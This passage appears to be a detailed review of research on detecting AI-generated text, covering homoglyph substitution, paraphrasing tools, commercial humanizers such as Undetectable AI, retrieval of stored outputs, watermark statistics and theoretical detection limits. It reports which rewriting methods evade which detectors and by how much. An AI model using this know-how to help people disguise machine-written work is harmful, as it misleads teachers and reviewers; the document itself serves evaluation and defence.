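Some newer statistical detectors resist homoglyphs without clean-up. Luminol-AIDetect, from La Cava and Tagarelli, measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling the sentences within each paragraph, which usually disturbs machine text more than human text. The detector derives several numbers from the two perplexities, such as their sum, difference and ratio. It compares each with the values typical of human and machine texts in the same genre, then classifies the text by majority vote. It missed 0.6%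 of RAID's homoglyph texts, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9%.

La Cava and Tagarelli credit the shuffling with smoothing out the noise from individual characters. But homoglyphs also inflate both perplexities, which raises their sum and probably their difference. Both values tend to be larger for machine texts anyway, so the detector may instead be treating any text with extreme values as machine-written. The experiment can't rule this out because it altered only the machine texts.

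### Mixed alphabets as evidence

Unlike paraphrasing, homoglyph substitution leaves a trace, and Macko and colleagues suggest treating mixed alphabets within a single word as a warning sign. Spell-checkers can also flag homoglyphs, though they weren't designed to. In 2020, Wolff and Wolff noticed that Google Docs underlined some, but not all, of their altered words.

Some text mixes alphabets for innocent reasons. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific articles are full of Greek symbols. Chemists, for example, write "β-carotene" and "μg". Someone who types in both Russian and English can also mix alphabets by accident, because the Cyrillic с is on the same key as the Latin c in the usual Russian layout.

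Shill and Nandi's figures give a rough idea of how common such characters are in unaltered text. Their short table changed 60 of 2,160 unaltered documents from RAID (about 3%) and 17 of 2,160 from DetectRL (about 1%), so those documents contained at least one of its characters for some ordinary reason. Some of the characters may be phonetic symbols, since the table includes the g of the phonetic alphabet and RAID contains Wikipedia articles, which often give pronunciations.

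A rule that flagged any document with one odd character would therefore lead to false accusations against about as many people as a detector set to a 1% false positive rate, or more. Counting the words that mix alphabets is much safer. A scientific abstract might contain a handful of Greek letters, mostly standing alone or before a hyphen. If a tenth of the letters in a 300-word essay were replaced, about 120 words would mix alphabets, which no ordinary typing habit produces.

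Such a pattern shows that someone altered the text or copied it from an altered source. It doesn't show that a machine wrote the text, since people also use homoglyphs to hide their own style. An examiner who finds such a pattern has a good reason to ask the student for an explanation, and can normalise the text and score it again.

### Whether commercial detectors normalise

The detectors in these experiments are mostly research software. In 2024, Creo and Pudasaini wrote that commercial tools such as Undetectable AI are also vulnerable, but none of the seven detectors they tested was a commercial product of that kind.

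The best evidence on commercial products is indirect. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that several commercial systems score above 99 on RAID, where the main measure is the TPR at 5% FPR. RAID's test set covers unaltered text and 11 kinds of alteration, including homoglyphs. If these 12 groups are equally large, a detector that scores above 99 overall can miss at most 12% of the homoglyph texts. Provided that the commercial scores cover the altered texts, as those of the open systems appear to, these products must handle RAID's homoglyphs fairly well.

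Detectors could catch text with homoglyphs by normalising it (changing look-alike characters back to standard letters), by training on altered texts or by treating odd characters as a sign of machine authorship. The companies don't publish their models, so outsiders can't inspect the method. Stray Cyrillic letters in a writer's own essay would count against it under the last method but not the first. A university could test for normalisation by submitting the same human-written essay with and without a few look-alikes. A product that normalises fully would give both copies the same score.

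## Whether detectors catch paraphrased text

Whether a detector catches a paraphrased text depends mostly on the tool that rewrote it. Detectors still flag much of the text reworded by older paraphrasers or general-purpose chatbots, and some flag more of it than of the originals. Some commercial humanizers are far better at evading detection. In an August 2026 study, two leading detectors caught most machine-written abstracts, but missed more than 96% of them after a commercial humanizer had rewritten them.

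### The 2023 result

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built a paraphraser, DIPPER, by training a model on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novel, which say the same thing in different words. They had three language models write 300-token passages, ran each passage through DIPPER once, and tested five detectors at a 1% false positive rate.

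One of the five, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower the probability a language model assigns to it. Machine text usually loses more probability than human text, because the model that wrote it had already chosen likely words. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the passages by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, but only 4.6% after DIPPER had rewritten them. Krishna and colleagues cut the original, the paraphrase and the matching human text to the same number of words, so a change in length can't explain the drop in detection.

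DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 70.3% to 4.6% at the strongest paraphrasing setting, which changed both the wording and the order of the content. At the mildest setting, it still caught 28.7%. The 70.3% starting rate was unusually high. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of unaltered passages by OPT-13B, a larger model, and none by GPT-3.5, so the researchers had to raise the false positive rate to 20% to measure any effect on GPT-3.5 text. Apart from the watermark test, no detector caught half of the unaltered passages by the two larger models, so by 2023 paraphrasing was mostly defeating detectors that were already failing on newer models.

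Watermark detection held up best, catching every GPT-2 XL passage before paraphrasing and 57.2% after the strongest rewrite. A paraphrase keeps some stretches of the original wording, and the test still counts the green tokens in them, whereas homoglyphs scattered through a text break up nearly every stretch. RankGen, a model trained to judge how well a passage continues a given opening, caught more of the GPT-2 XL passages after paraphrasing, rising from 13.5% to 28.5%, probably because the paraphrases were worse continuations.

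### The October 2026 retest

Shill and Nandi repeated the test with nine detectors on the RAID texts, which DIPPER had again rewritten once.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | Caught at 1% FPR, original | Caught at 1% FPR, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
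| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |

AUROC rose for five detectors, but all nine caught fewer texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars' detection rate fell by an estimated six percentage points. The drop is statistically significant, but its true size could be anywhere from about one to 13 points.

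Binoculars' own figures show how its AUROC can rise while it catches fewer texts. AUROC is the average share of human texts that a machine text outscores. A machine text caught at 1% FPR outscores at least about 99% of human texts, which can be rounded to all of them. Before paraphrasing, Binoculars caught 74% of machine texts, which therefore contributed about 0.74 of its 0.854 AUROC. The 26% it missed contributed the other 0.114, so on average a missed text outscored about 44% of human texts (0.114/0.26), slightly worse than chance.

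After paraphrasing, the 68% of texts that Binoculars caught account for 0.68 of the 0.935 AUROC. The 32% it missed account for the other 0.255, so a missed text now outscored about 80% of human texts on average. DIPPER raised the AUROC considerably by making the hardest texts look much more machine-like, but Binoculars still missed them because its threshold sits above 99% of human texts. DIPPER also pushed some of the easier texts just below that threshold.

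Shill and Nandi attribute the rise in detection after paraphrasing to the signature that a paraphraser leaves on everything it rewrites. The gap between generators makes this plausible. On unaltered text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for ChatGPT but only 0.430 for MPT, an older open model, when MPT drew its words at random from its predictions. If DIPPER adds some of its own patterns to both models' text, it makes MPT's output easier to detect and ChatGPT's harder. A study that used only ChatGPT's texts could not have found a rise, because their AUROC was already at the maximum of 1. Part of the rise comes from comparing paraphrased machine text with untouched human text, because DIPPER makes human writing look more machine-like too.

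Paraphrasing text once with DIPPER no longer hides most of it from Binoculars or the best version of Fast-DetectGPT. It still works well against weaker methods such as plain log-likelihood, which detected less than a third as many texts after paraphrasing.

### Seven Central European languages

Macko and Kopal compared ten detectors on texts that a DeepSeek model had paraphrased. The table gives the share of machine-generated texts each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

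| Detector | Type | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained on Central European text | 88.2% | 94.6% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Trained on Central European text | 85.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Trained on Central European text | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Trained on Central European text | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | Trained on other text | 16.6% | 50.4% |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa | Trained on other text | 14.8% | 16.1% |
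| Longformer | Trained on other text | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 44.0% | 24.6% |
| Binoculars | Statistical | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| LLM-Deviation | Statistical | 20.7% | 9.4% |

Six of the seven trained detectors caught more of the paraphrased texts than of the originals, and Llama-3.2-3B missed less than half as many. The exception, Longformer, had hardly worked on the originals. All three statistical detectors caught far fewer of the paraphrased texts than of the originals.

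The training data may explain why the four detectors trained on Central European text held up so well. Half of their machine-written examples were social media posts, which language models had produced by paraphrasing human posts three times. The detectors had therefore learned what a paraphrase by a language model looks like, though Macko and Kopal didn't test whether this was the reason. This explanation can't account for the results of BLOOMZ-3B, which had no such training and caught three times as many paraphrases as originals. DeepSeek's writing may be closer than the older models' output to the machine text that BLOOMZ-3B learned from.

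Paraphrasing hurt the statistical detectors most in Hungarian, where Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.530. In German it fell only from 0.812 to 0.792. The loss of signs of machine authorship doesn't seem to explain this difference by itself, because it should have lowered the German score about as much. The difference may come from how well DeepSeek writes Hungarian or how well mGPT, the multilingual model these detectors used for scoring, predicts Hungarian text.

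### Three rounds of rewriting with Mistral

In Creanga and Dinu's experiment with Mistral-7B, a RoBERTa detector still caught 95% of texts after three rounds of paraphrasing. It missed 2% of texts translated from English through French and German and back, and 6% of texts rewritten by a model that simplifies sentences.

In Creanga and Dinu's results, rewriting made the texts slightly harder to detect. The detector's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and its misses rose from none to 5%. They nevertheless argue that the detector responds to complexity, and that rewriting made the texts easier to detect because it raised verb diversity, their measure of complexity, from 0.77 to 0.92.

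The rise in diversity is itself doubtful because the rewrites were much shorter, with about 18 verbs against 50. Suppose a typical original has 50 verbs, 38 of them different, for a diversity of 0.76. If 12 verbs appear twice each and the other 26 once, 18 verbs picked at random will contain only about 1.5 repeats, for a diversity of 0.92. If a single verb accounts for all the repeats, the 18 verbs will contain about 3.7 of them, for a diversity of 0.80. Shortening the text alone could therefore produce anything from a fifth of the measured rise to all of it.

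Creanga and Dinu's other data give the explanation only weak support. When Mistral wrote for a five-year-old, the few texts that escaped detection had a verb diversity below 0.50, including a story about a food chain that repeats one sentence pattern. Extreme repetition may help a text pass. But human texts had the lowest average diversity, 0.57, and the detector still gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1. A detector that mainly tracked verb diversity would have scored them much lower.

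### Commercial detectors

Most of the detectors discussed so far are free research software. Universities are more likely to pay for commercial products, which several teams tested in 2025 and 2026.

The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a study that Patrick Traynor and colleagues presented in May. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a clone of each, and tested both sets on the five most popular commercial detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human-written papers and missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the machine-written ones. The highest error rates may belong to different detectors, since one that flags almost everything misses very little. Two of the five did well until the researchers asked the models to use more complex vocabulary, which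 made those detectors much less reliable. The article doesn't name the products or their versions, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular detector has improved since.

The request for complex vocabulary affected the models' original writing, so no existing text was paraphrased. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also did no paraphrasing when it measured how well detectors catch imitations of a particular author. For each of 99 writers, it showed three 2026 models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) five of the writer's passages and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. It also had the models write on the same topics from a plain prompt. Each condition produced 297 passages of about 500 words.

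The detectors caught nearly every passage written from a plain prompt but missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Their miss rate was highest for scientific writing, at 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part machine, as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's misses from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages from before 2022, while Originality.ai flagged 19.

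In Karr and colleagues' study (August 2026), humanizing with Undetectable AI had a much larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash either edited 642 published abstracts or wrote new ones from the papers. Before humanizing, Pangram missed about 3% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. Both missed more of the edited ones, so the table's figures before humanizing are higher. After humanizing, Pangram's average score on the more recent papers fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 counts as machine-written.

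| Test | Detector | Text | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | Style imitation | 10% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | GPTZero 2026-05-11-base | Style imitation | 11% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | Style imitation | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | Gemini's abstracts | 13.5–19.4% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | The same, after Undetectable AI v11 | 96.6–98.5% |
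| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | GPTZero | Gemini's abstracts | 38.4–44.2% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | GPTZero | The same, after Undetectable AI v11 | 96.0–96.1% |

The two products' scores also agreed much less after humanizing, with their rank correlation falling from about 0.73 to between 0.10 and 0.19. A second detector is therefore little help with humanized text, because both detectors usually give it a low score.

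Karr and colleagues found that both detectors gave higher scores to abstracts with more long words and more academic vocabulary. Undetectable AI reduced the use of both kinds of words, which may be how it evades detection, though the evidence is only a correlation. In the Florida study, however, asking for more complex words made text harder to detect. Rare words and standard academic words may affect detectors differently, because rare words make a text less predictable, while academic vocabulary is typical of chatbots.

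### Humanizers in 2025 and 2026

Earlier tests of humanizers found smaller effects. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) ran 201 machine texts through the humanizer GPTinf and mixed them with 201 human texts. F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.750 to 0.553 for Binoculars and from 0.759 to 0.659 for a trained RoBERTa detector. The RoBERTa detector's drop was about half as large as that of Binoculars, though they describe it as almost no loss. The scores before humanizing appear to come from a much larger sample, so the choice of texts could explain part of each drop.

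*Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (July 2025) tested three commercial products on 49 samples, including DeepSeek text that a paraphraser had reworded in its "humanize" mode. Copyleaks scored 71% on that text, QuillBot's detector 58% and GPTZero 52%. With so few samples, the differences between the products mean little, but all three scored much higher on text that had not been humanized.

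The newest evidence is the October 2026 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used for their audit of facts. Seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that each humanizer's output was written by a human, and the averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, so the choice of humanizer matters a great deal. Undetectable AI had the lowest average, although it had evaded Pangram and GPTZero almost every time in Karr and colleagues' study.

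Several differences between the two tests could account for this. Karr and colleagues used scientific abstracts and a setting for doctoral-level articles, while the leaderboard used essays, blog posts, emails and marketing copy. Karr and colleagues reported results for two detectors, while the leaderboard averages seven. Detector companies may also have trained their detectors on Undetectable AI's output between the tests. A test of one version on one kind of text is therefore poor evidence of how a humanizer will do a few months later.

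Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with an open humanizer, using 92 passages from US federal agencies. Language models rewrote each passage in a stereotypical AI style, and the humanizer then rewrote the result. One of the five detectors was Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. They asked it whether a human or an AI had produced the text.

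| Detector | AUROC, AI-style text | AUROC, humanized text |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 0.435 | 0.661 |

Humanizing hurt the two detectors that had worked best and helped the other three, which had been close to guessing. Before humanizing, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored well below chance (0.37 and 0.39) on passages rewritten by 2026 models, meaning they tended to rate the AI versions as more human than the human originals. Improving on those scores doesn't make them good detectors.

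Jev still caught 57% of the humanized passages at a 5% false positive rate, while the other detectors caught 20% or less. But Wang and colleagues set the threshold for that rate on the same texts they tested, which inflates every detector's results. At its ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. The AI texts were also rewrites of human prose in a deliberately exaggerated style, so the results may not apply to essays that a chatbot writes from scratch.

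Rewriting steered by a detector's own feedback evades detection much more reliably than plain paraphrasing does.

### Why the results conflict

Paraphrasing can make machine-written text easier or harder to detect, depending on both the detector and the paraphraser. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) gives the clearest evidence because it applies several rewriting tools to the same set of machine-written Reddit comments. The table gives AUROC scores.

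| Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, which copies a given author's style | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Paraphrasing with DIPPER made the comments easier for both statistical detectors to catch, while paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini made them harder to catch. Testing only one or only the other would have led to opposite conclusions about how paraphrasing affects detection.

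StyleDetect reverses the order. It uses a network trained to place texts by the same author close together whatever their subject, and compares each new text with 100 samples from the models that wrote the originals. By that measure, a GPT-4o-mini paraphrase still resembles the original models, while DIPPER and TinyStyler move the text further away. StyleDetect is told which models to look for, which a teacher usually doesn't know. That advantage doesn't fully explain its results, though, because a detector that had the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style scored only 0.73 on the unaltered comments.

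The threshold matters as much as the tools. Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa detector caught 95% of texts after three rewrites, but at its threshold it also flagged 76% of human scientific abstracts. Pangram caught under 4% of texts after one rewrite, but flagged none of the 306 human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. A detector that flags most formal prose will also flag most rewrites of it. Similarly, when Karr and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, as a detector, it still flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized texts, but it had also flagged 47% of the human abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so its flags were weak evidence.

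Much of the disagreement over whether paraphrasing evades detectors disappears when the paraphraser, detector and false positive rate are specified for each result. The remaining disagreement is about Fast-DetectGPT, which got better at detecting English text after DIPPER paraphrased it, but worse at detecting text in Central European languages after DeepSeek paraphrased it. The tests used different paraphrasers, languages and scoring models, so they can't show which of these caused the difference.

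### Training on rewritten text

Developers can add paraphrases to a detector's training data. RADAR, from 2023, was trained against a paraphraser that was learning to evade it. In Shill and Nandi's retest, paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered RADAR's AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.857 and its catch rate from 24% to 21%. The drop was small partly because RADAR caught few texts to begin with, and Binoculars still caught three times as many of the paraphrased texts.

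In January 2025, Masrour and colleagues reported that a detector they had trained on the output of humanizers recognised humanized text at a low false positive rate, including text from humanizers it had not seen in training. But in the study published in August 2026, the product from their company, Pangram, missed almost everything that Undetectable AI had rewritten. Either the product didn't include the method, or the method didn't carry over to a newer humanizer. The two studies don't establish which, but if the method didn't carry over, such training can go out of date quickly.

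Another approach tries to undo the paraphrase before scoring the text. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes a model that guesses the original wording from the paraphrase. A separate program first decides which texts look paraphrased, and only those go through the model. With the better of the two programs tested, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit comments, and from 0.92 to 0.98 and 0.91 to 0.96 on two other collections. With the cruder program, the AUROC on one collection fell from 0.92 to 0.86, so the method can make detection worse when it picks the wrong texts. A second ordinary paraphrase does not have the same effect. When Shill and Nandi tried one, the gap between the average Fast-DetectGPT scores of machine and human texts shrank from 4.80 to 1.18.

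A detector can also judge several documents by the same writer together. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that machine text that passed as human when judged one document at a time became distinguishable from human text again as more documents were judged together. A university could do this with a student's work over a term, but not with a single essay.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

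All these methods look for traces in the text. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed a different method, called retrieval, in which the company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes. Anyone with a suspicious text can then ask the company whether it has stored something similar. A paraphrase should still resemble the stored original because it keeps most of the meaning.

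To search its stored outputs, the company converts each one into a form that it can compare quickly, such as a list of numbers that summarises the meaning. It converts the suspicious text in the same way, finds the most similar stored output, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Krishna and colleagues compared a measure of meaning with BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. BM25 worked better, because even a heavy paraphrase usually keeps names and technical terms.

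With 3,000 stored answers by GPT-2 XL, BM25 caught 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased ones at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The best of the other methods, the watermark, caught 55.8%. A larger store makes detection harder because a human text is more likely to resemble at least one stored output and cause a false match. Keeping the FPR at 1% then requires a higher similarity threshold, which fewer paraphrases reach. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the share caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style text.

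A popular chatbot would store far more than 15 million outputs. The detection rate for Wikipedia-style paraphrases fell by about 2.5 points each time the store doubled. A service answering 4 million requests a day would store 1.5 billion outputs in about a year, and if that trend held, searching them would catch roughly 64% of such paraphrases. The trend may not hold over such a range, and Krishna and colleagues didn't test a store that large. The search also did poorly on short texts, catching fewer than a quarter of 20-word paraphrases, and its detection rate levelled off only at around 50 words.

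Detecting text by searching a company's saved answers raises a privacy problem, because the company has to keep every answer it gives, and someone could learn about other people's conversations by submitting guesses and seeing which ones match. The method also covers only the company's own models. It can't find text from an open model that somebody runs on their own computer, and a teacher would have to ask every company in turn. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes a month, and that a search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Use has grown a great deal since then, but companies could also add hardware.

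Retrieval avoids one theoretical objection to detection. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that as machine text becomes more like human text, even the best possible detector will do no better than guess. Krishna and colleagues reply that this applies only to detectors that judge the text itself. A search of stored outputs works equally well however human the writing looks, because it only checks whether the model produced something similar. For the same reason, a match doesn't show who wrote the text. If a student has a chatbot tidy an essay she wrote herself, the tidied version goes into the store and will match when she hands it in.

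## Whether extra length gives a paraphrased text away

Extra length helps a detector only if the longer text still shows enough signs of machine authorship per word, and paraphrasing can remove more of those signs than the added words make up for. Macko and Kopal raised the idea in a single sentence about their Central European texts and did not spell out the reasoning, which presumably runs like this:

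1. Paraphrasing makes a text longer.
2. Detectors judge longer texts more accurately.
3. The added words carry traces of a machine.
4. A paraphrased text is therefore easier to catch than its original.

Most of the rewrites that researchers measured in 2026 grew, by a quarter to about fourfold, while those from 2024 mostly shrank. Whether the growth affects detection depends on how detectors use length and on what the added words look like.

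### How much length can help in theory

*Who Wrote This?* compares human and machine writing to two lotteries, each of which gives every possible text some probability of being drawn. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the lotteries are. A machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to a given set of texts, such as all those containing the word "thorough". TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. If half the texts come from each source, the best possible detector gets (1 − TV)/2 of them wrong. At a TV of 0.2 that is 40%, against 50% for guessing.

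The texts that a detector flags also form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by at most the TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on AUROC from this:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. With the same TV of 0.2 and a threshold strict enough to keep the FPR at 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts.

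Sadasivan and colleagues expect the TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people. They couldn't calculate it for real prose because there are far too many possible texts, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels instead. Larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text than smaller ones. This result covers only one family of models, from 2019, and undisguised text from a much newer model can still be far from human prose. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram caught about 97% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote itself and flagged none of 306 human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Even if Pangram's true FPR was 1%, the TV for those abstracts would be at least about 0.96.

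In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that the total variation distance (TV) between AI-generated and human text grows with the amount of text. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's sentences contain a comma, only 40% of people's sentences do, and nothing else distinguishes them. One sentence is weak evidence, but a detector that counts the sentences with commas across a document does much better, provided that each sentence is independent of the others.

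| Sentences | TV | Limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as sentences accumulate, and that the number of sentences needed to reach a given AUROC is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single sentence. Halving δ therefore quadruples the amount of text a detector needs. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, reports an estimate from this theoretical work that about 500 words should be enough even when the TV is very small. In the comma example, 500 words would be about 25 sentences, which fits the estimate. But 500 words can't be enough for every small TV, because a detector would need a hundred times as much text if 51% of the chatbot's sentences had a comma and 49% of people's did.

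Real sentences aren't independent either, because sentences on one topic resemble each other. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues adds terms to the required length that grow with this dependence. *DHMark* (2026) gives a practical example from watermarking. When random deletions damaged 500-token texts, the watermark stayed valid in 80% of cases. At 1,000 tokens it survived almost all the kinds of damage tested, but 3,000 tokens brought no further gain. The paper suggests that long machine output becomes repetitive, so the extra tokens mostly repeat evidence the detector already has.

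### How much signal a longer paraphrase can afford to lose

Chakraborty and colleagues' result compares long and short texts from the same source. Paraphrasing changes the source as well as the length, so δ may fall while the number of sentences rises.

A paraphrase can make a text longer and still make it harder for Fast-DetectGPT to catch. In the earlier example, each token exceeded the average by 0.45, the standard deviation per token was 1.5, and a 100-token text scored 3. If a paraphrase doubles the text to 200 tokens but cuts the excess to 0.25 per token, the score drops to 2.4.

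The score depends on the excess per token multiplied by the square root of the length, so a longer text can keep the same score with a smaller excess per token. A text that doubles in length can lose 29% of its excess per token before its score falls below the original score, and one that quadruples can lose half. The abstracts that Undetectable AI lengthened by 27% could lose only 11%.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a similar trade-off in a different way. Its theorem on longer texts guarantees an amount of evidence that depends on the text's length multiplied by (1 − α)², where α is the share of a machine text that resembles human writing. If a rewrite makes 30% of a text human-like, the text has to be about twice as long for the same guarantee.

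The limit on AUROC doesn't protect text with homoglyphs from detection. That limit is low only when machine text resembles human text, and people almost never put Cyrillic letters inside English words. The TV between heavily altered machine text and untouched human writing must therefore be close to 1, and a program that counts words with mixed alphabets could separate the two almost perfectly. Extra length makes this easier, since every added sentence brings more such words. Detectors missed these texts because they measured something else. Similarly, a detector's failure on paraphrases doesn't show that the TV is small, since another detector might find the difference.

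### What happens when researchers vary the length

Shill and Nandi tested the effect of length without any rewriting. They cut a fifth of their documents to 50, 100 and 200 words, and cut the human texts to the same lengths to avoid comparing short texts with long ones. They kept each detector's threshold at the value that flagged 1% of full-length human texts.

Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of the full-length machine texts but only 32% at 50 words, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. Both results follow from its formula, under which scores rise with length for machine texts but not for human texts.

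Binoculars performed consistently at every length. It divides one per-token average by another, so its typical score doesn't depend on length. The output of some generators may also score so far outside the human range that 50 words are enough to detect it. Short texts should still give noisier averages, and Shill and Nandi don't explain why this affected Binoculars so little.

RADAR separated machine texts from human texts less well at 50 words. It caught 74% of the machine texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 23 points to 13. If paraphrasing changed only length, lengthening a very short machine text would therefore help Fast-DetectGPT, make little difference to Binoculars, and make RADAR less likely to flag it.

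The Central European data offer a rougher comparison. In that collection, human-written news articles averaged 115 words and human-written social media posts nine. Seven of Macko and Kopal's ten detectors had a higher AUROC on news than on posts, including Fast-DetectGPT (0.849 against 0.762). The other three did worse on news, with BLOOMZ-3B as low as 0.563, against 0.763 on posts. News and posts differ in style as well as length, so some of these differences are not due to length.

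Still, Fast-DetectGPT improved much less with length than it would if each word added equal, independent evidence and the scores followed a bell curve. Under those assumptions, going from nine words to 115 should have raised its AUROC from 0.762 to about 0.99. One reason may be that the detector can barely distinguish some generators' text from human text. Its AUROC was only 0.63 on Mistral's texts, against 0.97 on Llama 2's, and a weak signal takes a lot of text to add up.

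Chakraborty and colleagues ran the most direct test on paraphrased text in 2023. They reworded machine-written documents with Parrot, a small paraphrasing model, and scored them with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. Paraphrasing lowered the detector's performance by about 15%, making a paraphrase harder to detect than an original of the same length, but longer paraphrases were still easier to detect than shorter ones. Extra length would make a paraphrase easier to detect than its original only if the gain from length outweighed that loss, and they didn't measure how much length Parrot added.

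Another of their results probably overstates how much longer texts help. They gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the texts were independent and the scores normally distributed, a second text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The way they paired the texts may explain the rest of the increase, for example if the same text appeared in both training and test pairs.

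Training can also lead a detector to treat length itself as a sign of AI writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* describes research in which ChatGPT's answers tended to be longer than people's answers to the same prompts. A detector trained on such data without any control for length would be more likely to flag a lengthened paraphrase, but it also tends to classify long human texts as machine-written.

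### Whether the added words carry a watermark

The effect of added words on watermark detection can be calculated, because the detector counts green tokens. The z-score described earlier is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance (γ = 0.25), half the tokens in a watermarked text are green, and paraphrasing lowers this to 30%. The table gives the average z for each case and for a text with no trace left.

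| Tokens | 50% green | 30% green | 25% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 800 | 16.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0 |

Watermark detectors often require a z-score above 4. The original text reaches that after about 50 tokens and the paraphrase after 1,200, or roughly 900 English words. Paraphrasing has cut the surplus of green tokens over chance by a factor of five, from 25 percentage points to 5, so the detector needs 25 times as much text. If the paraphrase has removed the watermark completely, the z-score stays around 0 however long the text is.

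The middle column assumes that the whole text keeps 30% green tokens, which is reasonable when a long original leads to a long paraphrase. It doesn't hold for words the paraphraser adds, because a paraphraser without the same watermark picks green tokens only by chance. Suppose a 200-token paraphrase has 60 green tokens, 10 more than chance would produce. If the paraphraser adds another 200 tokens, about 50 of them will be green. The surplus is still 10, but chance variation grows with length, so z falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and the watermark becomes harder to detect.

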